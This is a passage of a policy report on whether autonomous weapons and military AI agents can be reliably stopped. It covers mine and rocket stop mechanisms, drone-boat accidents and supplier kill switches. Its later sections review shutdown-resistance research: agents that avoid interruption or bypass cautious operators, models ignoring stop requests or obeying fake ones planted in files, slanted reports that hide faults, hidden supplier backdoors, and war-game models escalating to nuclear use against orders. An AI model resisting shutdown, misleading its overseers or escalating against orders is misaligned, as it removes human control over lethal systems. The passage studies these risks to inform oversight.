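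The protocol defines self-deactivation as the irreversible exhaustion of an essential component, such as a battery. This avoids most of the stopping chain because nobody has to notice a fault or send a message, and jamming cannot keep the battery from running out. The drawback is that deactivation can take 120 days, during which a mine can kill many people.

The rule has gaps. Hand-laid mines are exempt if soldiers fence, mark and watch the area. Scattered anti-vehicle mines need a self-destruct or similar mechanism and a backup only "to the extent feasible", and the protocol sets no maximum failure rate for them. On one point, the protocol is more carefully drafted than the Pentagon's AI principle. Some mines have an anti-handling device, which sets them off when anyone tampers with them. The protocol forbids self-deactivating mines whose anti-handling device can keep working after the mine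 has deactivated, since they could still kill someone who picked them up.

The protocol took effect in December 1998 and has 107 parties, according to the UN's treaty record, *Protocol II, as amended on 3 May 1996*. Governments have held their main UN talks on autonomous weapons under the same convention. In 2018 the United States told the experts' group there that automatic self-destruction and self-deactivation were among the ways autonomy could reduce harm to civilians. The group was due to report to the convention's review conference in November 2026. Any deactivation clause from these talks could follow the mine rule, which sets both a failure rate and a deadline. A clause requiring only that operators be able to deactivate a weapon would permit a switch that works half the time. An inspector can check compliance with a specific limit, such as no more than 1 in 1,000 weapons still being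 able to fire ten minutes after losing the link.

Rockets have a stricter standard. If a rocket strays from its course, a flight termination system destroys it or cuts its thrust. For space launches, the US Code of Federal Regulations (2011) requires these systems to have a predicted reliability of 0.999 at 95% confidence, and military test ranges use the same figure. The Range Commanders Council's *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard* (2025), written for White Sands, Point Mugu and other ranges, has separate test requirements for receivers, batteries and explosive charges, and calls for an analysis of single-point failures.

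To show a reliability of 0.999 with complete rockets, engineers would have to destroy about 3,000 of them without a failure. Testing parts is much cheaper. If a rocket carries two termination systems that fail independently, each may fail up to 3.2% of the time, since $0.032^2 \approx 0.001$. About 95 trials without a failure are enough to support that figure for one design. Butler and Finelli doubted the assumption of independence for software, and it is doubtful here too, because two identical systems can share a manufacturing fault. Engineers can at least give each system its own battery and wiring, and then look for anything the two still have in common.

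A stop mechanism can also fail by stopping a weapon that was working properly. US launch rules require that no single part of the ground command system can, by failing, block a termination command or send an unwanted one. Designers of American nuclear weapons face an especially hard version of this problem under the "always/never" rule, which says a weapon must always work when the president orders its use and must never explode otherwise. Design criteria from 1968 limit the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion to one in a billion over a warhead's life in normal conditions, and one in a million in an accident such as a fire.

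| Requirement | Highest failure rate allowed | Clean trials to show it at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered mine destroys itself within 30 days | 1 in 10 | 30 |
| Scattered mine no longer works after 120 days | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Flight termination system works on command | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Warhead does not explode in an accident | 1 in 1 million | 3 million |
| Warhead does not explode in normal conditions | 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion |

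Warhead designers rely on physics instead of running three billion trials. For example, a warhead cannot detonate without a part that fails in a fire before the heat can break down the barriers around the firing circuit. Designers can heat that part and the barriers in a laboratory and compare the temperatures at which they fail.

### Testing the switch without the network

Engineers can test each of these mechanisms separately from the system it stops. A timer or radio receiver has few inputs, and if it has its own hardware and power, a neural network next to it doesn't change how it responds. Testers can run a receiver 3,000 times on a bench, in heat, cold and vibration, and the results stay valid after somebody retrains the network. In Federal News Network's *Defense Innovation Board seeks ‘off switch’ to keep rogue AI in check*, Milo Medin, a Google vice-president who worked on the Defense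 Innovation Board's principles, proposed supervising the software with separate hardware or "a dedicated processor". He thought this would be harder for cyber operations, where the Department can't limit a system's scope as it can in the physical world.

The separation fails if the learned software has to carry out the stop. A proved relay can cut a boat's engine, but if stopping a damaged aircraft requires a neural network to land it, testers still have to test the network. The separation also fails if the receiver shares a processor with the network and a processor crash disables both.

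Test-range standards don't fully apply in war. On a range, a safety officer monitors a single rocket over certified radio equipment, and nobody is trying to jam the signal. The 0.999 reliability figure covers the termination hardware, not whether the officer notices a problem in time. Missiles in operational service generally carry no flight termination system, partly because an enemy who learned the command could use it.

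### Calling off a loitering munition

Some loitering munitions already let an operator break off an attack late. The operator of a Switchblade, a small American one, watches its video and can wave it off, then commit it to another target. This is a good safeguard against a civilian who walks into view, but it has a point of no return, which depends on the munition's speed. Suppose that it dives at 50 metres a second. If the operator needs 1.5 seconds to see a child and react, the link adds 0.2 seconds, and the munition takes one second to pull away, then it travels

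$$50 \times (1.5 + 0.2 + 1) = 135 \text{ metres}$$

before it is clear. A child who appears when it is 100 metres out is beyond help. Testers can measure all of these delays, including the operator's, so the abort distance belongs in the weapon's specification.

After a wave-off, the munition is still in the air with a live warhead and a draining battery, so it also needs a place to go and a rule for what happens when the battery runs out.

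An operator can call off an attack in its final seconds only if the radio link still works, and that is when the weapon is closest to any jammer protecting the target. Machine vision lets the weapon continue without the link, but the operator can then no longer stop it. The V2U drone, which Russia has deployed, may have no operator. A human cannot stop a bad attack by that kind of weapon unless someone has added a link for the purpose.

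### Drone boats dead in the water

Three US Navy trials in 2025 give reasons to doubt that a stopped weapon is safe, an assumption used in the calculations so far.

In May, the Navy was trying to launch 30 drone boats that relied on Lattice, Anduril's autonomy software, when the boats rejected their inputs and automatically idled, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report excerpted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* The idle boats were a potential hazard to other vessels in the exercise, and crews towed boats to shore through the night until nine the next morning. The Navy said that everyone had handled the exercise safely, but four sailors warned in a follow-up report of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless someone immediately corrected and checked the software configuration. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military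 Tech Glitches* puts the number of idled boats at more than a dozen and includes Anduril's reply that the failures reported in the press are a "tiny fraction" of its thousands of tests.

Many cautious engineers would specify that a boat should idle after a bad input. The boats would probably have passed that night if the only criterion had been whether each one stopped.

Two months later, Reuters reported, a drone boat stalled during a test off California. While officials tried to fix a software glitch, another drone boat hit its starboard side, vaulted over the deck and landed back in the water. The boats came from rival companies, Saronic and BlackSea. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes the first boat as immobile and adrift, and the second as approaching at high speed. A following boat needs more distance to avoid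 a stationary boat than one that is slowing down. With the earlier figures of 20 metres a second and a half-second delay, it needs a gap of only about 10 metres if the boat ahead brakes at the same rate, but it has to detect a stationary boat from 110 metres away.

In the June accident, a support boat was towing a drone boat out of a marina, with the drone's engine in neutral and its autonomy software disabled. DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* quotes a Navy spokesperson who said an "inadvertent command" turned the engine on, and the drone then accelerated past the support boat and capsized it. Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026) reproduces a fuller account from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, in which an operator on the dock accidentally sent a message that disabled the drone's safety lock. In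 autonomous mode, the software was meant to keep the drone 80 metres away from every other object, but the drone was still roped to the support boat. It sped off, swerved from side to side and threw the captain into the water, then turned and advanced towards the overturned boat. Another captain steered his own vessel into its path. Nobody was seriously hurt.

It is still unclear why the drone boat turned back. But the distance rule, presumably added to prevent collisions, may well have started the trouble, because the boat could not obey it while on a tow rope. The captain must have noticed the fault at once and wanted the boat to stop, which are the first two steps of the stopping chain. But he had no way to take control, so his chance of stopping it was zero, however good the mechanism on board was. Engineers later added a physical button to block accidental commands and made the boats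 display their mode prominently. Both changes are cheap, and the button doesn't depend on a radio message.

A source with direct knowledge told Reuters that both the June and July accidents stemmed from software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and the outside autonomy software. The Pentagon's innovation unit then paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, whose software was running on the boat in the June accident. L3Harris said the operator who made the mistake was not its employee.

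If one stopped boat in ten gets hit or causes an accident before a crew can recover it, the 0.88 from the earlier example falls to 0.79. That share depends on the surroundings, since a stopped boat is much less safe in a shipping lane at night than alone on a calm lake. Stopping a planning agent halfway can also be dangerous. If someone deactivates it after it has ordered three of five units to move, the other two stay behind, perhaps without the cover they were counting on. A requirement for a safe state therefore has to specify where the system may stop, for how long, and who recovers it or finishes its work. Testers then have to try the stop among other moving vehicles, as the Navy did unintentionally.

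### Who holds the switch

The supplier of a commercial language model may also be able to stop the system. In NSPM-11, the White House tells agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that troops depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) makes an exception for prior approval that covers disabling as well as modifying, so a supplier could presumably shut a system down with permission. The memorandum is less clear about this.

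Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* describes this as the central demand on companies, with penalties in their contracts. Agencies are to end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, though they can grant exceptions for up to a year. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) interprets the termination clause as aimed at AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. Whatever its contract says, a company that runs a model on its own servers can still turn them off, so the Pentagon would need its own copy on computers it controls.

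Under the new rule, a company can't withdraw a deployed model on its own, even over safety concerns, according to The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands*. There is a good case for this, since a supplier could go bankrupt, be hit by a cyberattack, or change its policy in the middle of a battle, and soldiers would suffer for it. But a supplier may also be the first to notice a fault, because it sees the same model fail for other customers. It can still warn the Pentagon, which then has to decide, and a slow decision is one way the stopping chain breaks. The ban on unapproved modifications is easier to support, because with it testers should know when their old results no longer apply.

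The words "or adversary" cause a problem the drafters may not have intended. If a drone stops when it loses its link, any enemy with a jammer has the capability to prevent its use. Read literally, the memorandum requires agencies to remove that capability, which would also remove one of the most effective ways to stop a faulty weapon. Yet the memorandum also requires military AI to be controllable. The overdue update to Directive 3000.09 would be the natural place to settle which requirement takes priority.

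A dispute over the supplier's side of this has reached the courts. According to Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, it began when Anthropic declined to remove two restrictions on its model, covering lethal autonomous warfare and the surveillance of American citizens. According to Anthropic's appeal brief (2026), the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk under two statutes, and the designations ended up in different courts.

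In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended one designation in March 2026 and ruled it unlawful in August. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that she found the Pentagon's continued pursuit of work with Anthropic after the designation inconsistent with a real fear that the company would "poison its software". But the federal appeals court in Washington refused in April to suspend the second designation, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026), and upheld it on 25 September by two votes to one. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling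 still stood in mid-November.

The government's argument was mainly about trust. Its lawyer told the judges in May that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Anthropic's side replied that the law required the Pentagon to try less intrusive measures first, and that the Pentagon could have stopped buying the model instead (Bloomberg, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, 2026). Lawfare's analysis concedes that Claude poses "some concerning vendor reliability issues" for the government but argues that the designation goes beyond what the statute allows.

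Judge Gregory Katsas also worried at the hearing that, even setting aside any real-time kill switch, "the model is unpredictable". Other companies' models are unpredictable too, and taking the switch away from the supplier would not change that.

It is also unclear how anyone could verify that a supplier has no influence left over a model. The Pentagon can disconnect the model from the supplier's network and confirm that it still runs. But the supplier trained the model, and could in principle have trained it to respond harmfully to one particular input. Random tests would almost certainly miss this behavior, and inspectors can't find it by reading the model's weights.

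## Whether an AI agent has reasons to resist being switched off

The behaviour of some software can affect whether an operator notices a fault, whether a stop command gets through, or whether the system obeys. Such software is itself part of the stopping chain, which this report has so far described as if the weapon either receives a command or doesn't. Testing the switch separately is then not enough. Here, a system has a "reason" to avoid shutdown if avoiding it scores higher on whatever measure the system's behaviour tends to maximise. This doesn't require fear or a wish to live.

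A target recogniser has no reason to resist being switched off, so if it mislabels a bus as a missile launcher, the error is not an attempt to stay on. Training adjusted its weights to reduce labelling errors, and no label it could give would have kept it running for longer.

### Learning from interruptions

Software that learns a control task by trial and error is a harder case, because an interruption can change its score. Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), describe a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in boxes from outside. Half the time it rains, and an operator has to shut the robot down outside and carry it in, so it earns nothing. Going outside is therefore worth only 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors, where it avoids interruptions, even though it has no concept of an off-switch.

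Whether this happens depends on the learning rule. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the robot's estimate of the long-run score from taking action $a$ in situation $s$. After each step, the robot moves this estimate towards a target. Two standard methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, use different targets:

$$\text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') \qquad\qquad \text{Sarsa: } r + \gamma\, Q(s',a'_{\text{taken}})$$

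Here $r$ is the reward, $s'$ is the next situation, and $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. If an operator overrides the robot's next action, Q-learning still uses the best action available, so the override doesn't lower the estimate. Sarsa uses the action the operator forced on the robot, so it learns lower estimates for situations that lead to overrides. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible in this sense, and that Sarsa is too if it uses the action the robot would have chosen.

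The proofs cover long-run behaviour in a finite world that the learner can explore repeatedly. They also treat the interruption as a change to the robot's behaviour, not as an event in its surroundings. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether engineers can easily fix policy-search methods, which adjust behaviour directly. This question matters more now than in 2016 because engineers train language models with methods of this kind.

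A simpler precaution for a weapon is to train the controller without interruptions, freeze its weights, and only then add the switch. The problem arises mainly when a system keeps learning while people interrupt it, and inspectors can check the training records to see whether that happened. In a programme like the X-62A's, where software learns partly from flights that safety trips can interrupt, an inspector should ask how trips are scored in the training data. Deleting the interrupted flights isn't a reliable solution, since Orseau and Armstrong warn that this is also likely to bias what the software learns.

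### Shutdown as an obstacle to a goal

An AI agent that plans can have a reason to avoid shutdown even if nobody has ever interrupted it. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". An agent with the goal of keeping a supply route open could treat its own shutdown as something that would close the route.

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, called an agent corrigible if it cooperates with its makers' attempts to correct it. They proposed that an agent with a shutdown button should shut down when somebody presses it, not prevent anyone from pressing it, not cause anyone to press it, build other systems only if they also obey the button, and otherwise pursue its normal goal. Nayebi (2026) points out that corrigibility is a safety target that doesn't require specifying all of human value. This makes it attractive for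 weapons, because nobody can fully specify harm.

The obvious design gives the agent its normal score if nobody presses the shutdown button, and a fixed reward for shutting down if somebody does. Suppose the mission is worth 10 points and there is a 50% chance that operators will press the button. The agent can give up 1 point of mission value to change that probability to 10% or 90%.

| Reward for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Make pressing less likely | Make pressing more likely |
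|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 | **8.5** | 4.5 |
| 10 | **10** | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 16 | 13 | 9.7 | **15.3** |

Only the middle row is safe. The bottom row may be the most alarming for a weapon, because Soares and colleagues note that an agent with too large a reward for shutdown might deliberately cause harm to make people switch it off.

The balance also breaks as soon as the mission's prospects change. Soares and colleagues therefore examined a correction term that keeps the two cases equal at all times. The agent then obeys the button and won't give up anything to change the odds in the simple way shown above. But it acts as if nobody will ever press the button. One bad effect is that it can favor plans that cause the button to be pressed. Suppose it earns 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, an average of 5. If it builds a device that presses the button on tails, it expects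 10, because it ignores the case where the button is pressed, and tails now happens only in that case.

The agent also will not give up even a little mission value to make the systems it builds obey the shutdown button. A military planning agent that writes instructions for drones could therefore stop on command while the drones carry on. *Human Control* (2023) accounts for this by distinguishing the agent's decision to obey from the shutdown of the system and all its subagents. A test of a planning agent should measure whether that full shutdown happens.

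None of the designs that Soares and colleagues tried met all five requirements. In 2024 the philosopher Elliott Thornley proved a more general result, which Thorstad sets out in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026). Thornley assumes that the agent's preferences are consistent in five fairly standard ways, and that the agent cares only about what follows from a button press, not about whether it tampered with the button. Such an agent will stop the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen when the button stays unpressed, and will cause the button to be pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen after a press.

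Thorstad argues that this theorem does not imply that dangerous agents would be hard to stop. A request to shut down is evidence that something has gone wrong, and an agent that gives weight to people's wishes won't treat obeying and disobeying as equivalent. Thorstad compares such an agent to a dog that would rather eat what it found on a walk but drops it when told to. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) also objects to a related set of theorems, which show that agents would avoid shutdown under most rearrangements of their values. Such a result reveals little about what an agent will do with the values it has.

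These are good objections to the idea that every capable agent must resist being switched off. They are less useful to an inspector, because somebody still has to show that the particular agent gives enough weight to an order to stop. Thorstad is also concerned with catastrophes that threaten humanity's future, where the evidence that something is wrong would be overwhelming. An order to call off one strike is much weaker evidence, especially if it comes without reasons.

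### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) found in *The Off-Switch Game* that an agent has a positive reason to leave its off switch alone if it aims at what its operator wants, is unsure what that is, and treats the operator's decision as information about it. In the game, the agent can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the operator decide.

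Say that an attack is worth +10 if it is right, with probability 0.6, and −20 if it is wrong, with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth $0.6 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 20 = -2$ on average, and switching off is worth 0. A perfect operator would approve only the right attacks, so deferring is worth $0.6 \times 10 = 6$. If the operator makes the wrong decision with probability $e$, either way, deferring is worth

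$$6(1-e) - 8e = 6 - 14e,$$

which is better than switching off only while $e$ is below about 0.43.

That threshold looks generous, and an agent facing a worse operator would merely switch itself off. The picture changes when the agent is more confident. In general, if $G$ is the expected gain from right attacks and $B$ the expected loss from wrong ones, deferring is the best option while

$$e < \frac{\min(G,\,B)}{G+B}.$$

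| Agent's estimate that the attack is right | Act at once | Defer to a perfect operator | Deferring is best while the operator errs less than | Best option above that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 43% | Switch off |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% | Act at once |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% | Act at once |

If a rushed operator is wrong 20% of the time, an agent that sees a 60% chance that its planned action is right defers, but an agent that sees a 90% chance has a reason to bypass the operator. If the second agent is overconfident and the true chance is 60%, acting yields −2 on average, whereas deferring would yield 3.2. This is plausible because learned recognisers are often overconfident. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues likewise conclude that an overconfident agent is hard to correct and an underconfident one is ineffective. Their example of an operator who should not have an off-switch is a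 toddler alone in a self-driving car.

The kind of error the operator makes also matters. An operator who approves everything protects nobody, but gives the agent no reason to avoid asking, because asking and acting lead to the same result. If an operator catches every wrong attack but also blocks a quarter of the right ones, deferring is worth $0.75 \times 9 = 6.75$ to the agent that is 90% confident, less than the 7 from acting at once. The agent therefore has a reason to bypass this more cautious operator. Delay can have the same effect. The original game has no penalty for waiting, but if a quarter of the right attacks become impossible while a perfect operator decides, deferring is again worth 6.75.

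*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that when an agent and its operator each know things the other doesn't, giving either of them more information can make the agent either more or less likely to defer to the operator. Improving an operator's screen is still worthwhile, but designers would have to check how it affects the agent's willingness to defer.

Researchers have published other objections:

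- Soares and colleagues had argued a year earlier that uncertainty about goals doesn't help if the agent's method of learning the goal is itself wrong. An agent that aims to maximise people's inner satisfaction might be unsure which drugs achieve this, and would still resist attempts to stop it from drugging them.
- Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that in their model the operator is the only source of information. An agent with other sources might disable the switch, consult them, and then decide for itself.
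- Their model of human error assumes that people go wrong mostly when little is at stake. A tired officer with ten seconds to decide may well do the reverse.

Whether a weapon obeys a shutdown order shouldn't depend on its estimate of the operator's reliability. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) sets a stricter target: once a shutdown instruction exists, blocking it must always be a worse choice than some alternative. A system that met this target would not block shutdown, however often its operator made mistakes.

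### Training agents to be indifferent

Thornley's theorem also suggests a remedy, which is to build agents that have no preference about when they shut down and so have no reason, on that account, to interfere with the button. Thornley and colleagues tried this on simple agents in small grid mazes (*Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, 2025), and Cullen, Garland and colleagues extended it to larger networks and to language models (*Towards Shutdownable Agents*, 2026).

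In the mazes, an agent collects coins until it shuts down, and one square holds a button that delays the shutdown. In one maze, the agent can reach a coin worth 2 in the normal time and a coin worth 4 if it presses the button first. It plays the same maze 32 times without remembering earlier runs. The reward for a coin of value $c$ in run $i$ is

$$\lambda^{\,a-\frac{i-1}{k}} \times \frac{c}{m},$$

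where $m$ is the most the agent could collect in a run of the length it chose, $k$ is the number of possible lengths, $a$ is how often it has already chosen this length, and $\lambda$ is 0.9. Dividing by $m$ makes the best short run worth as much as the best long one. The other factor penalises repetition. After two long runs, a third long one earns 0.9 and a short one earns 1.11. Since the agent can't remember what it did, its best policy is to pick a length at random and then do as well as possible in the time.

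The researchers measured neutrality and usefulness. Neutrality is 0 if the agent always picks the same length and 1 if, given two lengths, it picks each equally often. Usefulness is the agent's score as a share of the highest score possible for the length it picked.

| Systems tested | Neutrality, ordinary training | Neutrality, new reward | Usefulness, ordinary training | Usefulness, new reward |
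|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze agents, two learning methods | 0 and 0 | 0.75 and 0.77 | 0.67 and 0.64 | 0.74 and 0.74 |
| Four language models | 0.02 to 0.06 | 0.65 to 0.88 | 0.999 to 1 | 0.990 to 0.998 |

A model with a neutrality of 0.65 on a single question would choose one length about 83% of the time, so some of these models were still far from an even split. The language-model figures come from an October 2026 update to *Towards Shutdownable Agents*. The team reran the experiments with larger models and shuffled answer options after finding that the order of the options partly explained its earlier results.

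The update also includes a test closer to the real concern, in which the models could accept lower-quality work in exchange for changing the odds of when shutdown came. In one question, accepting raised the expected score from 5.1 to 5.5 but made the work 2 points worse whenever the shutdown happened, so an agent indifferent to the timing should decline. Models trained with the new reward accepted such trades 5 to 20 percentage points less often than models given ordinary training, and 17 to 27 points less often where there was less to gain. This is encouraging because the models had not trained on questions of that type. But they were answering multiple-choice questions about imaginary shutdowns, not running a long task that somebody then interrupted.

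Thorstad objects that indifference makes an agent give up too much. If the coin at the end of the longer run were worth 100, an indifferent agent would still take the short run half the time and average 51. The usefulness score doesn't reflect this loss because it compares each run only with others of the same length. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge the difference, but argue that in a less predictable world an indifferent agent still pursues its goals well. It behaves roughly like a person who is certain that nothing they do can change their chance of dying at any moment.

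If a combat drone is trained to be indifferent to shutdown, and the training treats being shot down as a kind of shutdown, the drone has no reason to spend fuel evading a missile. Its designers would need it to be indifferent to the operator's switch but not to enemy fire, and testers would then have to show that it distinguishes the two in combat. The problem is smaller for a planning agent on a server, which keeps running when a drone is lost.

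### From coding tasks to weapons

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) reports 63,000 tests of seven language models on software tasks. On average, the models did not comply with stop requests 0.8%, 3.6% and 1.4% of the time on three datasets, and the worst model did not comply 11.7% of the time on one of them. The models' stated reasons included unfinished work and doubt about who had sent the request. Thorstad recounts an earlier experiment in which three models resisted shutdown 88% to 95% of the time when they had not been instructed to allow it. The models may have prioritized finishing the task, or the instructions may merely have been ambiguous, since researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the effect in three leading models by making the instructions clearer.

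These results have little relevance to a target recogniser or an autopilot. They are more relevant to military planning agents, but the rates would probably differ. The tests involved no enemy and no lives at stake, and the only goals were those in the task. Training for military use might make an agent more obedient, or more determined to finish a mission.

Even the good scores are weaker evidence than they look. On one dataset, four of the seven models showed no non-compliance in 3,000 tests each. If those tests were independent, the upper limit on the failure rate would be 0.1%. But they came from only 50 recorded sessions, and tests from the same session may not be independent, so the limit could be as high as 6%.

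Stop orders to an agent need authentication, just as radio commands to a drone do. In the main runs, the agents could check a signature on the request. When they couldn't, the worst model's non-compliance on the same dataset rose from 11.7% to 47.5%. Biyani and colleagues also hid fake stop requests in files that the agents read. That model ignored all 32, while another stopped for 26. An enemy who could get a document into a planning agent's inbox could easily halt one that obeys such requests.

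An AI agent's compliance with a shutdown request is a fairly small factor in whether it can be stopped. In the remote-command example, the chance of stopping a faulty drone was 68%. If the drone's software also had to comply, and failed to do so 3.6% of the time, the chance would fall to 65%. A separate switch that cuts the power or blocks the firing signal avoids that loss because it works whether or not the software complies.

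A shutdown switch only helps if someone uses it, and Biyani and colleagues note that their tests don't cover agents that affect whether anyone requests a shutdown. A planning agent often writes the reports that would alert its operator to a fault. If slanted reports cut the operator's chance of noticing from 95% to 50%, the chance of stopping the drone falls from 68% to 36%, even if every switch works perfectly. The operator therefore needs a source of information that the agent neither writes nor filters.

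## Whether escalation can be recognised in time to stop it

A weapon can work as its operators intended, hit the right target and obey every order to stop, yet still escalate a conflict, because the other side may treat its action as the start of a bigger war. The fifth premise of the infeasibility argument is that neither the system nor its monitor can recognise when this is happening. That is largely true, and people often fail to recognise it too. But a machine can count shots and measure distances, and limits on these can stop some escalation that nobody has recognised.

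### Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation

In 2004, a US Air Force war game escalated out of control, surprising both the players and the people running it. The Air Force then asked RAND, a research organisation, to study the problem. RAND's *Dangerous Thresholds* (2008) distinguishes three ways a conflict can cross a threshold and escalate.

| Kind | What happens | Example | Main remedy |
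|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate | One side crosses a threshold knowingly | Germany begins unrestricted submarine warfare in the First World War | Deterrence |
| Inadvertent | One side means to act, but doesn't realise that the other will see the act as escalation | UN forces advance into North Korea in 1950, and China enters the war | Finding out where the thresholds are |
| Accidental | Nobody intended the act | German bombers hit London by mistake in August 1940, and Britain bombs Berlin the next night | Training, discipline and rules of engagement |

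Accidental escalation often begins with an unintended engagement, such as an attack on the wrong ship, so making such engagements rarer also reduces this risk. Deliberate escalation is a commander's decision, though a planning agent might recommend it, and no test of a weapon can prevent it. Inadvertent escalation is the hardest kind for an inspector to address because it can happen even when the system has met every requirement.

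In 1995, NATO planners chose Tomahawk cruise missiles to hit an air-defence target in Bosnia for purely practical reasons. NATO had not used cruise missiles in that conflict before, and Serbian and Bosnian Serb leaders interpreted the strike as a major escalation. A monitor comparing the strike with the planners' orders would have found nothing wrong.

Better intelligence about the enemy helps only if the enemy's threshold for escalating already exists. RAND points out that leaders often don't know how they will react until something happens, and that even the US government could not predict how it would respond if its satellites were destroyed. Testers would also struggle to identify the threshold in past cases. Historians long assumed that China entered the Korean War because UN forces were approaching the Yalu river, on its border. Chinese records now suggest that the threshold was the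 38th parallel, much further south.

### Two drones that only match each other

Suppose two patrol drones from rival countries meet over a disputed strait. Each follows a cautious rule of matching the other's approach speed and never exceeding it. Both radars read 10% high, which is within their specification. The first drone drifts towards the second at 2 metres a second. The second measures 2.2 and matches it, the first measures 2.42 and matches that, and so on. At one move a second, each is approaching at about 20 metres a second after 24 seconds.

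Both logs would show a drone that only matched its opponent's moves. If officers took a day to approve each move, the same sequence would take more than three weeks, and someone would probably call the other side.

More generally, let the first drone respond at $a$ times the second's speed, and the second at $b$ times the first's. Each full round multiplies the speeds by $ab$, so the confrontation grows whenever

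$$ab > 1.$$

The first drone's testers can measure $a$ but not $b$, which depends on the other country's drone. If $a = 0.9$ and $b = 1.2$, the speeds double about every nine rounds, even though the first drone always responds with less than it receives.

One side can still prevent this spiral by itself. If the first drone never exceeds 5 metres a second, the second will never exceed 5.5, however long they continue. This works because the second drone only reacts to the first, whereas an opponent who wants a confrontation can ignore the first drone's restraint.

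CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes the fear that fast interactions between machines will cause "flash wars". MIT Center for International Studies' *Wars Are Not Accidents* gives a reason to doubt this when it notes that few wars in history broke out without policymakers' authorisation. This is a good reason not to assume that every collision between drones leads to war. It is weaker evidence about weapons that can exchange fire before any policymaker hears of it, because past crises mostly gave leaders time to decide.

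### War games with autonomous weapons and language models

The direct evidence on speed comes mainly from games. RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) draws on an exploratory war game in which the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. Players also changed their systems' autonomy settings to signal resolve. An opponent would then have to work out whether a more autonomous weapon was a threat, a precaution or a technical choice. The researchers expect machines to be worse than people at understanding such signals, especially signals of de-escalation.

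Other researchers have had language models make the decisions. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes an early experiment by Rivera and colleagues (2024). Five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, acted for different nations and chose actions ranging from trade talks to nuclear attack. Rivera and colleagues calculated an escalation score from the severity of these actions. All five models escalated early on, sometimes suddenly. Peaceful actions were more common than escalatory ones, but most of the models in rare cases chose violent or nuclear escalation.

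A score of this kind lets researchers compare models, but it would give poor warning of escalation because the researchers set the thresholds in advance. A scale that grades air strikes by the damage they do would have missed why the Tomahawks in Bosnia mattered. In 2025, Xu and colleagues found similar behaviour in 12 newer models, including nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders, and better reasoning did not reduce the risk.

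In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran a more elaborate simulation, with 329 turns across 21 games. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers. On each turn, each side assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action that didn't have to match it. Both sides acted at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

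| Model | Games with tactical nuclear use or worse | Games with a strategic nuclear threat or worse | Games reaching all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

No model chose any of the eight options for making a concession. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear moves.

Payne also built in accidents, in which the simulation replaced a model's choice with a more extreme one and the opponent saw only the result. These were occasional, but they affected 86% of the games. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars happened this way, although it had already chosen extreme actions. In one, it chose a nuclear campaign that it described as "strictly limited to military targets", and the simulation changed this to all-out war.

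The forecasts are most relevant to the fifth premise, because an escalation monitor would have to make similar ones. They were fairly accurate in ordinary play but failed at some of the worst moments. Gemini once generated a warning that GPT-5.2's habit of making empty threats might hide a real strike, but it still predicted another threat and was annihilated. When the models underestimated an opponent, their forecasts were off by an average of 135 to 179 points, on a scale where tactical nuclear use begins at 450 and all-out war is 1,000.

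GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in about one in six of its open-ended games but in every game with a deadline. A tester who ran only the open-ended scenarios would have thought it one of the safer models. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference.

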